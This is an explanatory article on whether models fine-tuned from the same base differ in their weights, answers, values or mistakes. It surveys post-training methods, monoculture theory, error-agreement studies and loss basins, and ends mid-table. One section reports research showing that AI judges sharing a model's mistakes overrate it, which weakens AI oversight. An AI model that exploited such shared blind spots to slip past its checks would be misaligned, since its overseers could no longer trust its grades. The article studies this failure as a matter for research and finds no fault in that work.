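# Can fine-tuning make meaningfully different models from the same base model?

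## What is fine-tuning, and what would count as a different model?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that somebody has already trained. A company or a university group takes a large general model, trains it some more on a smaller dataset or towards a new goal, and ends up with a model that behaves differently: it answers questions instead of rambling on, or writes better code, or declines to help with a burglary. Most language models in use came about this way, and they go back to rather few starting points. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces family trees among the 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the leading website for sharing them, and one of its trees consists of a single IBM model and 146 derivatives. (In such trees some derivatives are compressed or merged copies, and not fine-tunes in the strict sense.)

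Whether models fine-tuned from the same base model can differ enough to be worth having side by side depends on what fine-tuning does to a model and on what counts as "different".

### From base model to released model

A language model is a very large function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Pretraining sets the weights by running the model on an enormous amount of text and, at each token, adjusting them to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. The result is a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, says, "A base model does not answer you." Given the question "What is the capital of Peru?", it may well continue with four more quiz questions, since quizzes on the web look like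 that.

The Allen Institute for AI publishes every step of its training, so its models make a convenient example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a base model trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion more of selected material ("midtraining"), then on 50 or 100 billion from a mix rich in long documents. The selected material already included instructions with answers and worked reasoning, so the line between a base model and a fine-tuned one is blurrier than the definition suggests, even though the objective up to this point is still to predict text. For the larger version, with 32 billion weights, these three stages took about 47 days and all later training took about 9. Models fine-tuned separately from the same base, called sibling models, therefore have most of their training in common.

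Developers use the term "post-training" for the fine-tuning stages that come after pretraining. The first is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on prompts paired with good answers. SFT maximises the same quantity as pretraining, the sum of log P(next token | everything before it), but counts only the tokens of the answer. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which runs these stages on a small model from the earlier Olmo 2 family, lists this objective. The resulting model imitates the answers. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 learned from about 2.27 million examples, with answers largely from other developers' models, including QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. A fine-tuned model can therefore resemble the models that produced its training answers as well as its base, which makes it harder to attribute similarities between fine-tuned models to a shared base.

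Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. The common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, compared with the model as it was before this stage. The preferences need not come from people. For the 200,000 pairs that trained the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues mostly took the better answer from a large Qwen model and the worse one from a tiny Qwen model. Further training Olmo 3 to imitate the large model's answers had made it worse, but pairing the same sort of answers with bad ones made it better, so the training objective evidently matters as well as the data.

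A variant trains a separate reward model to score answers, then has the language model generate new answers and trains it towards the ones that score highly. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, uses this for open-ended requests, where no program can check whether an answer is correct. Its reward model also comes from a Qwen model.

Developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) where a program can check the answer. The model attempts a set of problems, a checker scores the attempts, and training maximises the expected reward. Suppose the model tries a maths problem eight times and two attempts are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the average is 0.25, so the correct attempts score 0.75 above the average and the wrong ones 0.25 below it. Training makes the tokens of the correct attempts more probable and those of the wrong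 attempts less probable. If all eight fail, every attempt scores the average and the model has nothing to learn from, so the Olmo 3 recipe drops such groups. RLVR therefore depends on the model already succeeding occasionally. Some recipes also keep the model near its starting point by adding a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* uses a small KL penalty, while Ettinger and colleagues removed theirs and saw no instability.

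The order of the stages is only a convention. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a 375-billion-parameter model from the Institute of Foundation Models that went through reinforcement learning before SFT. The team trained five specialists from one checkpoint (for search, office work, tool use, science, and following instructions), merged their weights into a single network, and then ran SFT on 330 billion tokens. That is more than three times as many as Olmo 3 used in all of its midtraining, so fine-tuning can involve a lot of data. The merged model kept most of what each specialist had gained, which fits the idea that models fine-tuned from the same base stay close together in a region of weights that researchers call the pre-train basin.

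### Changing all the weights, or a few

All of these stages can run as full fine-tuning, in which every weight may change. Many fine-tunes instead use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed because storing a complete copy of a huge model for every customer or task is expensive. LoRA freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to them. For one weight matrix, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, write the result as

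W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

W₀ is the frozen matrix, with d rows and k columns. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Training changes only A and B. The rank r is a small number the developer chooses, and α is a constant that scales BA, the matrix added to W₀. B starts as all zeros, so the model is identical to the base model when training begins.

A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, B and A each have 4096 × 8 = 32,768 numbers, so LoRA trains 65,536, or 0.39% of the total. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general count as the rank, r, times the sum of the matrix's two dimensions. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues estimated that a hundred adapted versions would take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

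Training fewer numbers does not necessarily change a model less. The rank r limits BA to shifting a layer's output along at most r directions, but the shift along them can be large. On GLUE, an older set of language-understanding tests, Hu and colleagues got an average of 91.3 from a DeBERTa model by training 4.7 million numbers, compared with 91.1 from training all 1.5 billion.

### Variety within a model and between models

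"Diversity" has two meanings in this literature. Within-model diversity is how much one model's responses to the same prompt vary, and between-model diversity is how much different models' responses differ from each other. Either can be high while the other is low. Suppose two models are repeatedly asked for a joke. If each always tells the same joke, but not the same one as the other model, they have no within-model diversity but differ completely from each other. If both draw on the same hundred jokes in the same proportions, each is varied, but using both adds no variety over using one. Only between-model diversity bears on whether fine-tuning can make different models, and increasing the randomness with which a model picks its tokens does not by itself create any.

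Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured both. They gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, repeating each request 50 times per model, and scored how close the answers were in meaning. For the 25 models they report in detail, the average similarity between answers from different models was 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. Those models came from many developers, so a common base cannot be the only reason models sound alike. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the paper's baseline was the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts, which is easy to exceed. Any two metaphors about time will be more alike than a metaphor and a piece of tax advice. They find that some similarity remains under a stricter comparison, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

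### Different in what respect?

Two models can differ at several levels:

- Weights: the stored numbers themselves, and the size and shape of the gap between one set and the other.
- Internal representations: the patterns of activity that a text sets off inside the network, for instance whether both models treat "wolf" as close to "dog".
- Answers: the text that comes out, including its tone, length and format.
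- Values: what the model favours where no answer is simply correct, such as how it weighs honesty against kindness.
- Mistakes: which questions the model gets wrong, and which wrong answer it gives.

Two models can differ at one level and not at another. For example, reordering the neurons within one layer of a network, along with their connections, makes the list of weights quite different but leaves every answer exactly the same.

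*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) provides a less artificial case. LoRA and full fine-tuning reached nearly identical accuracy on the task they trained for, but LoRA added strong new directions, which the paper calls "intruder dimensions", to the weight matrices, and full fine-tuning did not. The paper links these directions to forgetting what the model had learned in pretraining. Two models that perform the same on the training task can therefore behave differently on other text, so any claim that two models give the same answers applies only to a particular set of questions.

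Two models can also answer in obviously different ways and still make the same mistakes. Olmo 3 Think writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, while its sibling Olmo 3 Instruct answers at once. They are easy to tell apart, but this difference doesn't show whether they fail the same exam questions.

Two models with the same accuracy can also make different mistakes. If each gets 80 questions out of 100 right, they may miss the same 20 or two sets of 20 with no overlap. Researchers therefore look at error agreement, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The next section gives measurements of it for siblings.

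Which of these differences are meaningful depends on what the second model is for. A writer who is bored with one model's prose needs a model with a different style, and may not care if both make the same errors. If a hospital wants a second opinion on a scan, a change of tone wouldn't help, because it needs a model that makes different errors from the first.

### Why anyone would want different models

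One purpose is to build an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models. Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time and the ensemble takes a majority vote. If their mistakes are independent, the vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the vote is right 80% of the time, no better than a single model. Jiang and colleagues warn of a similar problem in ensembles of language models, whose members may have too much of their training in common.

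The same arithmetic applies, with higher stakes, when one model checks another's work. If a model makes errors in 10% of cases and an independent checker misses 10% of those errors, errors get through in 1% of cases. A checker with exactly the same blind spots lets through the full 10% and gives its owner a false sense of security.

People also want different things from a model. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 independent judgements on each of many answers and often found that raters disagreed about which of two good answers was better. In those cases, reward models and other automatic judges matched human ratings less closely. A reward model that encodes a single standard of quality will push every model trained with it towards that standard, which suits some users and not others. To serve users with different preferences, models need to differ in their values and answers, and it matters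 much less whether they make the same arithmetic mistakes.

The remaining reason concerns the people affected by decisions. Someone who applies for a loan at several banks expects several chances. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, study cases where all k decision-makers wrongly reject the same person. If each of three banks has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting an applicant, the chance that all three do so is 0.1% when their errors are independent and 10% when they use the same model.

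### How a better algorithm can make things worse

Such hard cases might be acceptable if decisions improved overall. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show that decisions may not improve overall when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, a situation they call algorithmic monoculture.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates, then the firms take turns in random order, each hiring its highest-ranked candidate who is still available. A firm can rank with its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives every firm that uses it the same ranking. Welfare means the total quality of the two people hired.

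The firm that hires first does better with the algorithm. If the second firm uses it too, it always gets the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm uses its own ranking instead, it often gets its first choice, because the other firm has hired someone else. Under many models of ranking errors, when the two rankings are equally accurate, the first choice from an independent ranking is better on average than the second choice from the ranking the first firm used.

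As the algorithm becomes more accurate, it reaches a point where a firm whose rival uses it does equally well with the algorithm or a human evaluator. But a firm using a human does worse against an algorithmic rival than against a human one, because a more accurate rival that hires first is more likely to have taken the best person. So both firms would be better off if both used humans. If the algorithm becomes slightly more accurate still, each firm strictly prefers it whatever the other does, even though their total payoff is lower than if both used humans. This is similar to Braess's paradox in traffic, where adding a road can slow everyone down.

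The harm from monoculture is modest in the cases that Kleinberg and Raghavan compute. In one example with three candidates, welfare falls by about 4%. In another, with three firms, each firm gets about 0.551 with the algorithm and would have got 0.552 with humans. A sufficiently accurate algorithm is better than humans even when every firm uses it. Under one standard model of ranking errors, monoculture has no effect, and under another, with 15 candidates, sharing a ranking is better than using an independent one of equal accuracy. Welfare here counts only what employers get, so it leaves out the harm to an applicant whom every firm rejects. Still, the result shows that a model can be the best choice for each user without being the best choice for all of them together.

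This can happen even when the firms use different models, provided those models make the same errors, and a shared base may lead them to do so. Cohen and colleagues distinguish joint failures caused by randomness in training, which retraining on the same data can fix, from those caused by the data, which only more data can fix. For example, if a qualified group makes up one in a thousand of the population, a sample of a thousand people has about a 37% chance of including none of them. Every model trained on that sample may then reject members of the group, however many times one reruns the training.

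Their theorems are about simple yes-or-no classifiers and do not apply directly to language models, but something similar may hold for them. Sibling models share the trillions of tokens their base was trained on, and fine-tuning gives each of them some new data and a new objective. Does the shared base limit how different they can become, and if so, does it limit differences in their weights, representations, answers, values or mistakes? If it limited only how much their mistakes could differ, fine-tuning could still serve people with different values, but siblings would be poor checks on one another.

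## Do models from the same base give the same answers and make the same mistakes?

Sibling models start from the same weights, but this doesn't determine how similarly they behave in use. Researchers have compared models by the probabilities they give to the same text and by which questions they get wrong on the same exam. Most of this work covers large collections of public models that mix siblings with more distant relatives, so conclusions about siblings need some care.

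### How far fine-tuning moves a model's predictions

The probability that a language model gives to a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For two models P and Q, the KL divergence between these probabilities is

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

with the sum running over every possible text x. The result is the number of extra bits it takes, on average, to store text written by P using a code designed for Q. Suppose only two texts are possible, and P gives them probabilities of 80% and 20% while Q gives each 50%. Then KL(P, Q) is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5), or about 0.28 bits. Identical models score zero. The order matters a little: KL(Q, P) in this example is 0.32.

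Nobody can add up a sum over every possible text. Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, get round this by running each model on the same 10,000 passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and recording the log-probability it gives to each one. For any two models they take the difference in log-probability, passage by passage. Half the variance of those differences approximates the KL divergence, provided both models predict the passages fairly well. Dividing by the average length of a passage, 972 bytes, gives a figure in bits per byte, which makes it possible to compare models that cut text into different tokens. (A byte is roughly one English letter.)

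*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) used the same passages to find out which values are large and which small.

| Models compared | Median KL divergence (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Same design and data, different random seed | 0.12 |
| A model and its fine-tuned version | 0.40 |
| A model before and after rounding its weights to 8 bits | 0.44 |
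| Different sizes of one model series (Pythia) | 0.48 |
| Two random models of the same type | 0.95 |
| Two random models of any type | 2.2 |

The median of 0.40 comes from 66 pairs, in which the "base" is the parent listed for the fine-tuned model on Hugging Face. Some of these parents had already been fine-tuned, such as an instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma. The average over the 66 pairs is 1.5, nearly four times the median, because a few fine-tunes moved much further than the rest.

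"Type" means a family of models, such as llama-2, llama-3, mistral or gemma, and a family can include several base models. Meta pretrained each size of Llama 2 separately, but all the sizes and their fine-tunes count as llama-2. Some fine-tuned models also ended up in a category called "others", separate from the models they were fine-tuned from. The 0.95 figure therefore covers models from different bases in the same family as well as models from the same base.

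The 0.40 figure is the KL divergence between a base model and a model fine-tuned from it, not between two siblings fine-tuned from the same base. The approximation treats KL divergence as a squared distance, so we can work out the range for siblings that each have a divergence of 0.40 from their base. If fine-tuning moved both in the same direction, they could be identical. The divergence between them would be 0.80 if the directions were at right angles and 1.6 if they were opposite. Kishino and colleagues don't report which of these cases is typical.

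Being well above zero doesn't make 0.40 a meaningful difference. Rounding a model's weights to 8 bits moves it about as far, and people generally use the rounded copy as a cheaper replacement for the original. The scale probably also understates how much fine-tuning changes the answers to requests, because the passages are ordinary documents. A model that has learned to answer questions politely may still predict the next word of a scientific article much as its base did.

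The most surprising comparison is the one between seeds, which uses small Pythia models trained from scratch on the same data, with only the random starting weights and the order of the data changed. These models share no trained weights, yet they end up closer to each other than a typical fine-tune is to its parent. Pythia's training data was the Pile itself, so the models may look more alike on these passages than they would on other text. Even so, the result suggests that shared training data can make models alike without shared weights.

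The effect of a shared base is uneven in the nearest-neighbour lists that Oyama and colleagues give for three of the 1,018 models they mapped. The ten models nearest to Llama 3 8B mostly have Llama 3 in their names, and all lie within 0.33 bits per byte. However, the base version of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model is closer to a different DeepSeek base with another architecture (0.19) than to its own chat version (0.36). Further training on enough new data of a different kind can also leave a model closer to other developers' models than to its own family. Google made CodeGemma 2B by training a Gemma model further on code, and its ten nearest neighbours are all code models from other developers, the closest of them 2.5 bits per byte away.

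### Counting shared mistakes

KL divergence covers everything a model might write, and correctness doesn't matter for most of that text. The two common measures of shared mistakes are error agreement and the joint-failure ratio.

Models sometimes give the same wrong answer by chance. If two models each pick a wrong option at random on a four-option question, they will pick the same one a third of the time. The joint-failure ratio is the observed share of cases on which every model fails, divided by the share expected if the failures were independent, which is the product of the models' error rates. It does not depend on which wrong answer each model gives.

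Suppose two models each get 100 out of 1,000 cases wrong. If their errors are independent, they should both fail on 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 10 cases. If they both fail on 60, the ratio of actual to expected shared failures is 6. The highest possible ratio is 10, because they can both fail on at most 100 cases. If each model were wrong half the time, the highest possible ratio would be 2, so the ratio is hard to interpret without the models' error rates.

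Unrelated models can also have a high ratio if both find the same cases hard. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 cases are hard and 900 are easy, and each model fails on 77 of the hard cases and 23 of the easy ones. If their errors are independent within each group, we would expect both models to fail on about 59 of the hard cases (0.77 × 0.77 × 100) and less than one of the easy ones. That makes about 60 joint failures and a ratio of 6, as before.

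### Siblings that share more of their weights, or less

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) introduced the joint-failure ratio to test whether systems built from shared parts fail the same people. The models are small and old by current standards, but the researchers varied how much the models had in common, which surveys of public models cannot do.

They first trained simple classifiers, without a base model, for different tasks on census and credit records, such as predicting whether a person has a job or health insurance. They trained the classifiers either all on the same sample of people or each on its own sample from the same population. Error rates were nearly identical in both cases, but the classifiers generally failed together more often when they had learned from the same people.

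For images they used CLIP, a model from OpenAI trained on pictures and captions, and a set of celebrity photographs. One model had to tell whether the person was wearing earrings and another whether the person was wearing a necklace, and a joint failure was a photograph that both got wrong. They built the pairs in three ways, with five random seeds for each:

- Probing, which keeps every weight of CLIP fixed and trains only a simple classifier on top of it.
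- Full fine-tuning of CLIP.
- Training from scratch, with CLIP's architecture but random starting weights.

Bommasani and colleagues expected probing to produce the most joint failure and training from scratch the least. Probing did produce more than full fine-tuning, but training from scratch produced the most. They guess that the models trained only on celebrity photographs picked up the same quirks from them, while CLIP's much broader training helped the models built on it avoid this. If so, a shared base can make models' mistakes less alike than training each model from scratch on the same small dataset would.

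The language experiments started from RoBERTa, an early language model, and adapted it to classify film reviews, news articles, text from Yahoo and hate speech. They replaced training from scratch with BitFit, which trains only the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds to its output. BitFit leaves 99.92% of the base's weights unchanged, so if sharing weights made models fail together, its results should have been close to those of probing. Probed models again failed together most often, but BitFit models did so only about as often as fully fine-tuned ones. The number of weights that siblings share therefore doesn't predict how often they fail together, which fits Hu and colleagues' results with LoRA.

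These results are weaker evidence about second opinions than they look, because the models in each experiment were trained for different tasks and no two answered the same question. The four text datasets had no texts in common, so Bommasani and colleagues could only group the texts by whether they contained words like "he" or "she" and check whether all the models did badly on the same group. The models also failed together so rarely that the measurements were noisy. They dropped the image tasks for glasses and neckties because there was no photograph that all four models got wrong.

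### Error agreement across hundreds of models

The largest body of evidence on language models that answer the same questions comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). They used answers to multiple-choice exam questions from 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on HELM, a set of tests run by Stanford. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. Résumés have no answer key, so they hand-labelled a quarter of the résumé–job pairs and measured the correlation between the models' departures from the human rating.

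A regression then estimated how much more two models' errors coincide when the models have something in common. The accuracy row in the table below adds up the regression's effects for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

| | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 | 20 |
| Questions or pairs per model | 12,032 | 14,042 | 1,800 |
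| Average error agreement | 0.42 | 0.60 | (uses correlation) |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 0.13 | 0.33 | (uses correlation) |
| Effect of same developer | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021, not significant |
| Effect of same architecture | +0.076 | not included | not included |
| Effect of both models being more accurate | +0.050 | +0.135 | +0.086 |

Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard agreed on wrong answers more often than expected by chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM. Related models agreed more than unrelated ones. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing both a developer and an architecture added about 0.14 to the measured agreement, nearly three times the effect of accuracy. On HELM, where most models are commercial and their architectures are often secret, accuracy mattered much more than the developer.

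Common ancestry explains only part of this. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, an average pair of models with different developers and architectures agrees about 40% of the time, against 13% by chance. That gap is almost twice as large as the combined effect of sharing a developer and an architecture. Architecture is also a loose stand-in for a common base, because two models with the same network design may have been pretrained separately. Kim and colleagues did not isolate models that start from the same weights, so their estimate of 0.076 may be too low for those models.

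One pair of models on HELM comes close to a direct test. Meta's Llama 3.2 90B, which also handles images, and the text-only Llama 3.1 70B gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the larger model being based on the smaller one. Adding the ability to see images evidently changed its wrong exam answers very little. By the same measure, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from a company called Writer, agreed even more often, at 99.87%, though Kim and colleagues know of no published connection between them. A buyer who wanted independent opinions would have gained very little by choosing both.

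They also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. With 20 firms, each using a model picked at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If every firm had ranked people at random, the figure would have been 0.75 to the power of 20, or 0.3%. Some of that difference is justified, because the firms had the same job description and some applicants really were a poor fit. But the simulation shows that having many models on the market doesn't guarantee an applicant many separate chances.

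### Models that judge similar models

Developers increasingly use one model to grade another, and shared mistakes distort the grades. If the judge gives the same wrong answer as the model it is grading, it marks that answer correct. Kim and colleagues used each developer's most accurate model on HELM as the answer key for grading all the others. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge that gets a question wrong marks the right answer as an error.

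Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied this effect with a measure of their own, CAPA. It has the form

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement is the chance that the two models give the same answer when each picks according to its own probabilities. The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For example, two such models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would both be right on 64% of them and give the same wrong answer on 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or 1.3%, for an expected agreement of 65.3%. If the models being compared have those accuracies but agree on 80% of questions, κ is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than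 expected, and 1 is the maximum.

Nine models judged the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 exam questions without an answer key. They gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B only 67%, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the small Qwen 41%. Accuracy explains much of the correlation, since good models resemble good judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65 depending on the judge, which was significant for all nine. A judge from a different family can therefore still be biased if it makes the same mistakes as the model it judges, and one from the same family seems an especially poor choice.

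A model also tends to learn less from another model that is similar to it. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned larger models on the answers of smaller ones, known as weak-to-strong training, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, and they ended up better than the smaller models. They gained more on tasks where the two models had made different errors before training. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy. All these results are correlations. Showing that similarity causes the bias or the smaller gains would require making a model less similar without making it worse, which Goel and colleagues call an open problem.

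Like Kim and colleagues, they found that better models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same band, so a shared developer can't explain the trend. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models. This is a hint that fine-tuning may be making models from different bases more similar, perhaps because developers fine-tune on similar data, but the analysis is preliminary.

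### How much of the agreement comes from the questions?

All of these measures depend on a baseline for how much independent models would agree. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the usual baselines are too simple, and that much of the excess agreement can vanish with a better one. Nikhil Garg co-wrote both this paper and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, so one of the critics has also done this kind of research.

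Their main complaint is that the baselines account for how accurate the models are but not for how hard the questions are, which is the problem with the 100 hard cases in the example above. Wrong options also vary in how tempting they are. Suppose that, on a four-option question, 70% of the models that answer wrongly choose the same wrong option and 15% choose each of the other two. Two independent models that are both wrong will then agree 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15², or 54%, of the time. That is fairly close to the 60% average on HELM and well above the 33% for random errors.

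To allow for this, Jo and colleagues borrowed item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams. In its simplest version, the probability that model j handles item i correctly is

Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

where θⱼ is the ability of the model, dᵢ sets how easy the item is, aᵢ sets how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. They treated every answer option as a separate item, so a tempting wrong option gets its own difficulty. They then subtracted the predicted probabilities from the actual results and checked whether the remainders were still correlated between models.

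On both leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, the correlations shrank substantially once the analysis accounted for difficulty, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. When the analysis left difficulty out but was otherwise the same, the correlations were strong, as in the earlier work.

This doesn't prove that the models are independent, because a question's difficulty is measured only by how the models did on it. If every model has the same blind spot, the method attributes their shared failures to hard questions. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models' errors appeared unrelated. As they added other companies' models to the pool, the OpenAI models began to look correlated, although none of their answers had changed. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They conclude that they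 cannot tell whether the models on HELM are independent or so alike that the method cannot detect the similarity.

The objection most weakens the average agreement figures, such as 60% against a chance level of 33%. It also weakens the finding that better models make more similar mistakes. The questions that two strong models both get wrong are likely to be the ones with the most tempting wrong options, so agreement could rise with accuracy even if the models were unrelated. Goel and colleagues checked for this and found their measure only slightly higher on harder questions. That is some evidence that difficulty doesn't cause the trend, but it doesn't show how much of the overall agreement comes from the questions.

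Comparisons between pairs of models on the same questions are more reliable. Tempting wrong options can't easily explain why models from one developer agree more than equally accurate models from different developers, or why two Llama models give the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both are wrong, compared with 60% for the average pair on HELM. Nor can they easily explain the difference between probing and full fine-tuning in Bommasani and colleagues, where the tasks stayed the same and only the method changed. So there is fairly good evidence that related models share more mistakes than unrelated ones, but the evidence on how much unrelated models share is shaky.

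The baseline hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether one model will catch another's errors. In the example with 1,000 cases, the second model misses 60 of the first model's 100 errors, whatever the reason. But the reason does affect what to do about it. If the models fail together because they have the same base, a model from another base should catch more of the errors. If the cases are hard for every model, changing the base won't help much, and the money would be better spent on a more capable model or a human reviewer.

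## How far does fine-tuning move a model's weights?

If related models share mistakes because their weights are still close together, researchers should be able to see this by comparing the weights. A model with seven billion weights is a point in a space of seven billion dimensions, and fine-tuning moves the point. The distance between two points is easy to compute (the square root of the sum of the squared differences) but hard to interpret, because some moves change a model's behaviour a lot and others don't change it at all. Researchers therefore also look at what lies between the points.

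### Basins in the loss landscape

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the model does on a set of data. For a language model, the loss is usually the average of −log P(next token). If we treat every possible setting of the weights as a location and the loss there as its height, we get a landscape, and training moves the model downhill. A basin is a low region with higher ground around it.

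Nobody can map a landscape with billions of dimensions, but it is easy to check the straight line between two models A and B. This means mixing their weights in the proportions

W(λ) = (1 − λ)W_A + λW_B

and measuring the loss of the mixture for several values of λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.5, every weight is the average of the two models' weights. If the loss rises well above that of both models somewhere along the line, there is a barrier between them. If it stays low all the way, the models are "linearly connected", and researchers say that they lie in the same basin.

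Averaging the weights of two good networks usually produces a bad one. Take a tiny network with two neurons that computes

output = v₁ max(0, u₁x) + v₂ max(0, u₂x)

With u = (1, −1) and v = (1, −1), the output always equals x. If we swap the two neurons, u and v both become (−1, 1), and the output still equals x. But if we average the weights of these two networks, every weight is zero, so the output is always 0. A barrier therefore doesn't prove that two models behave differently. Finding no barrier is more informative, because it suggests that the two networks have similar parts in the same places.

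In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020), Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang ran this check on fine-tuned models. They took a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs, and trained it further on chest X-rays, ordinary photographs, clip art or quick sketches. Two networks fine-tuned on the same task had no barrier between them. Two networks trained from random weights did, even when both started from the same random weights. Pretraining therefore has to get the network into a basin first, and fine-tuning then usually leaves it there. A shared starting point alone is not enough to keep two models in the same basin.

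They also found that fine-tuning could start from an earlier pretraining checkpoint without losing accuracy, provided the run had already entered its final basin. So fine-tuning from a slightly earlier checkpoint probably wouldn't put the model in a new basin.

The weights of two networks fine-tuned on clip art ended up 178 apart, while those of two networks trained on it from scratch ended up 822 apart. These distances are meaningful only relative to each other. The contrast was similar for photographs and sketches but much weaker for X-rays, where the distance was 200 for fine-tuned networks and 255 for networks trained from scratch. The X-ray networks also moved furthest from the pretrained weights, by 237, compared with 157 to 195 on the other tasks. *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations* (2019) had reported a similar pattern, with weights moving less when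 the new dataset resembled the pretraining data.

We can use these distances to estimate how far two siblings moved in the same direction. If both clip-art networks moved 157 from the base and ended up 178 apart, the angle between their paths was about 69 degrees. The angle was about 70 degrees for photographs and sketches, and about 50 for X-rays. Random directions in a space this large are almost exactly at right angles, so the siblings had moved partly in the same direction. But most of each network's movement was not shared, even though both had trained on the same data. They could move in different directions without meeting a barrier because the floor of the basin is wide and fairly flat.

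These experiments compare siblings that learned the same task, so there is one loss to measure along the line. The idea of a common basin is less clear for siblings that learned different tasks. Attempts to combine the weights of such siblings have had mixed results. Merging the five K2-Horizon specialists worked well. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) tested standard merging methods on eight image classifiers, each fine-tuned with LoRA on a different dataset. One method, adding up the weight changes from all eight fine-tunes, gave a network with, on average, only 64% of the specialists' accuracy. It kept 97.5% of the specialist's accuracy on a dataset of scenes but 41% on house numbers.

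### What a single basin costs an ensemble

An ensemble's members need to make different mistakes, so ensembling is a practical test of whether staying in one basin matters. In *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023) ran this test on image classifiers, using five ResNet-50 networks pretrained separately on ImageNet. They built one kind of ensemble by fine-tuning five networks from the same pretrained checkpoint, and another by fine-tuning one network from each of the five checkpoints. In both cases they gave each network a new, randomly initialized final layer, fine-tuned all its weights, and averaged the five networks' predictions.

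They repeated this with supervised pretraining, which uses labelled images, and self-supervised pretraining, which uses images without labels. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and SUN-397 contains scenes in 397 classes. The table shows each ensemble's accuracy in per cent. It also includes Snapshot Ensembles and StarSSE, two methods designed to get more variety from a single checkpoint.

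| Pretraining and task | One checkpoint | Five checkpoints | Snapshot | StarSSE | Part of the gap StarSSE closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, CIFAR-100 | 85.65 | 86.82 | 86.04 | 86.30 | 56% |
| Supervised, CIFAR-10 | 97.52 | 97.69 | 97.30 | 97.39 | none |
| Supervised, SUN-397 | 62.23 | 64.65 | 63.63 | 64.20 | 81% |
| Self-supervised, CIFAR-100 | 87.33 | 88.10 | 87.11 | 87.63 | 39% |
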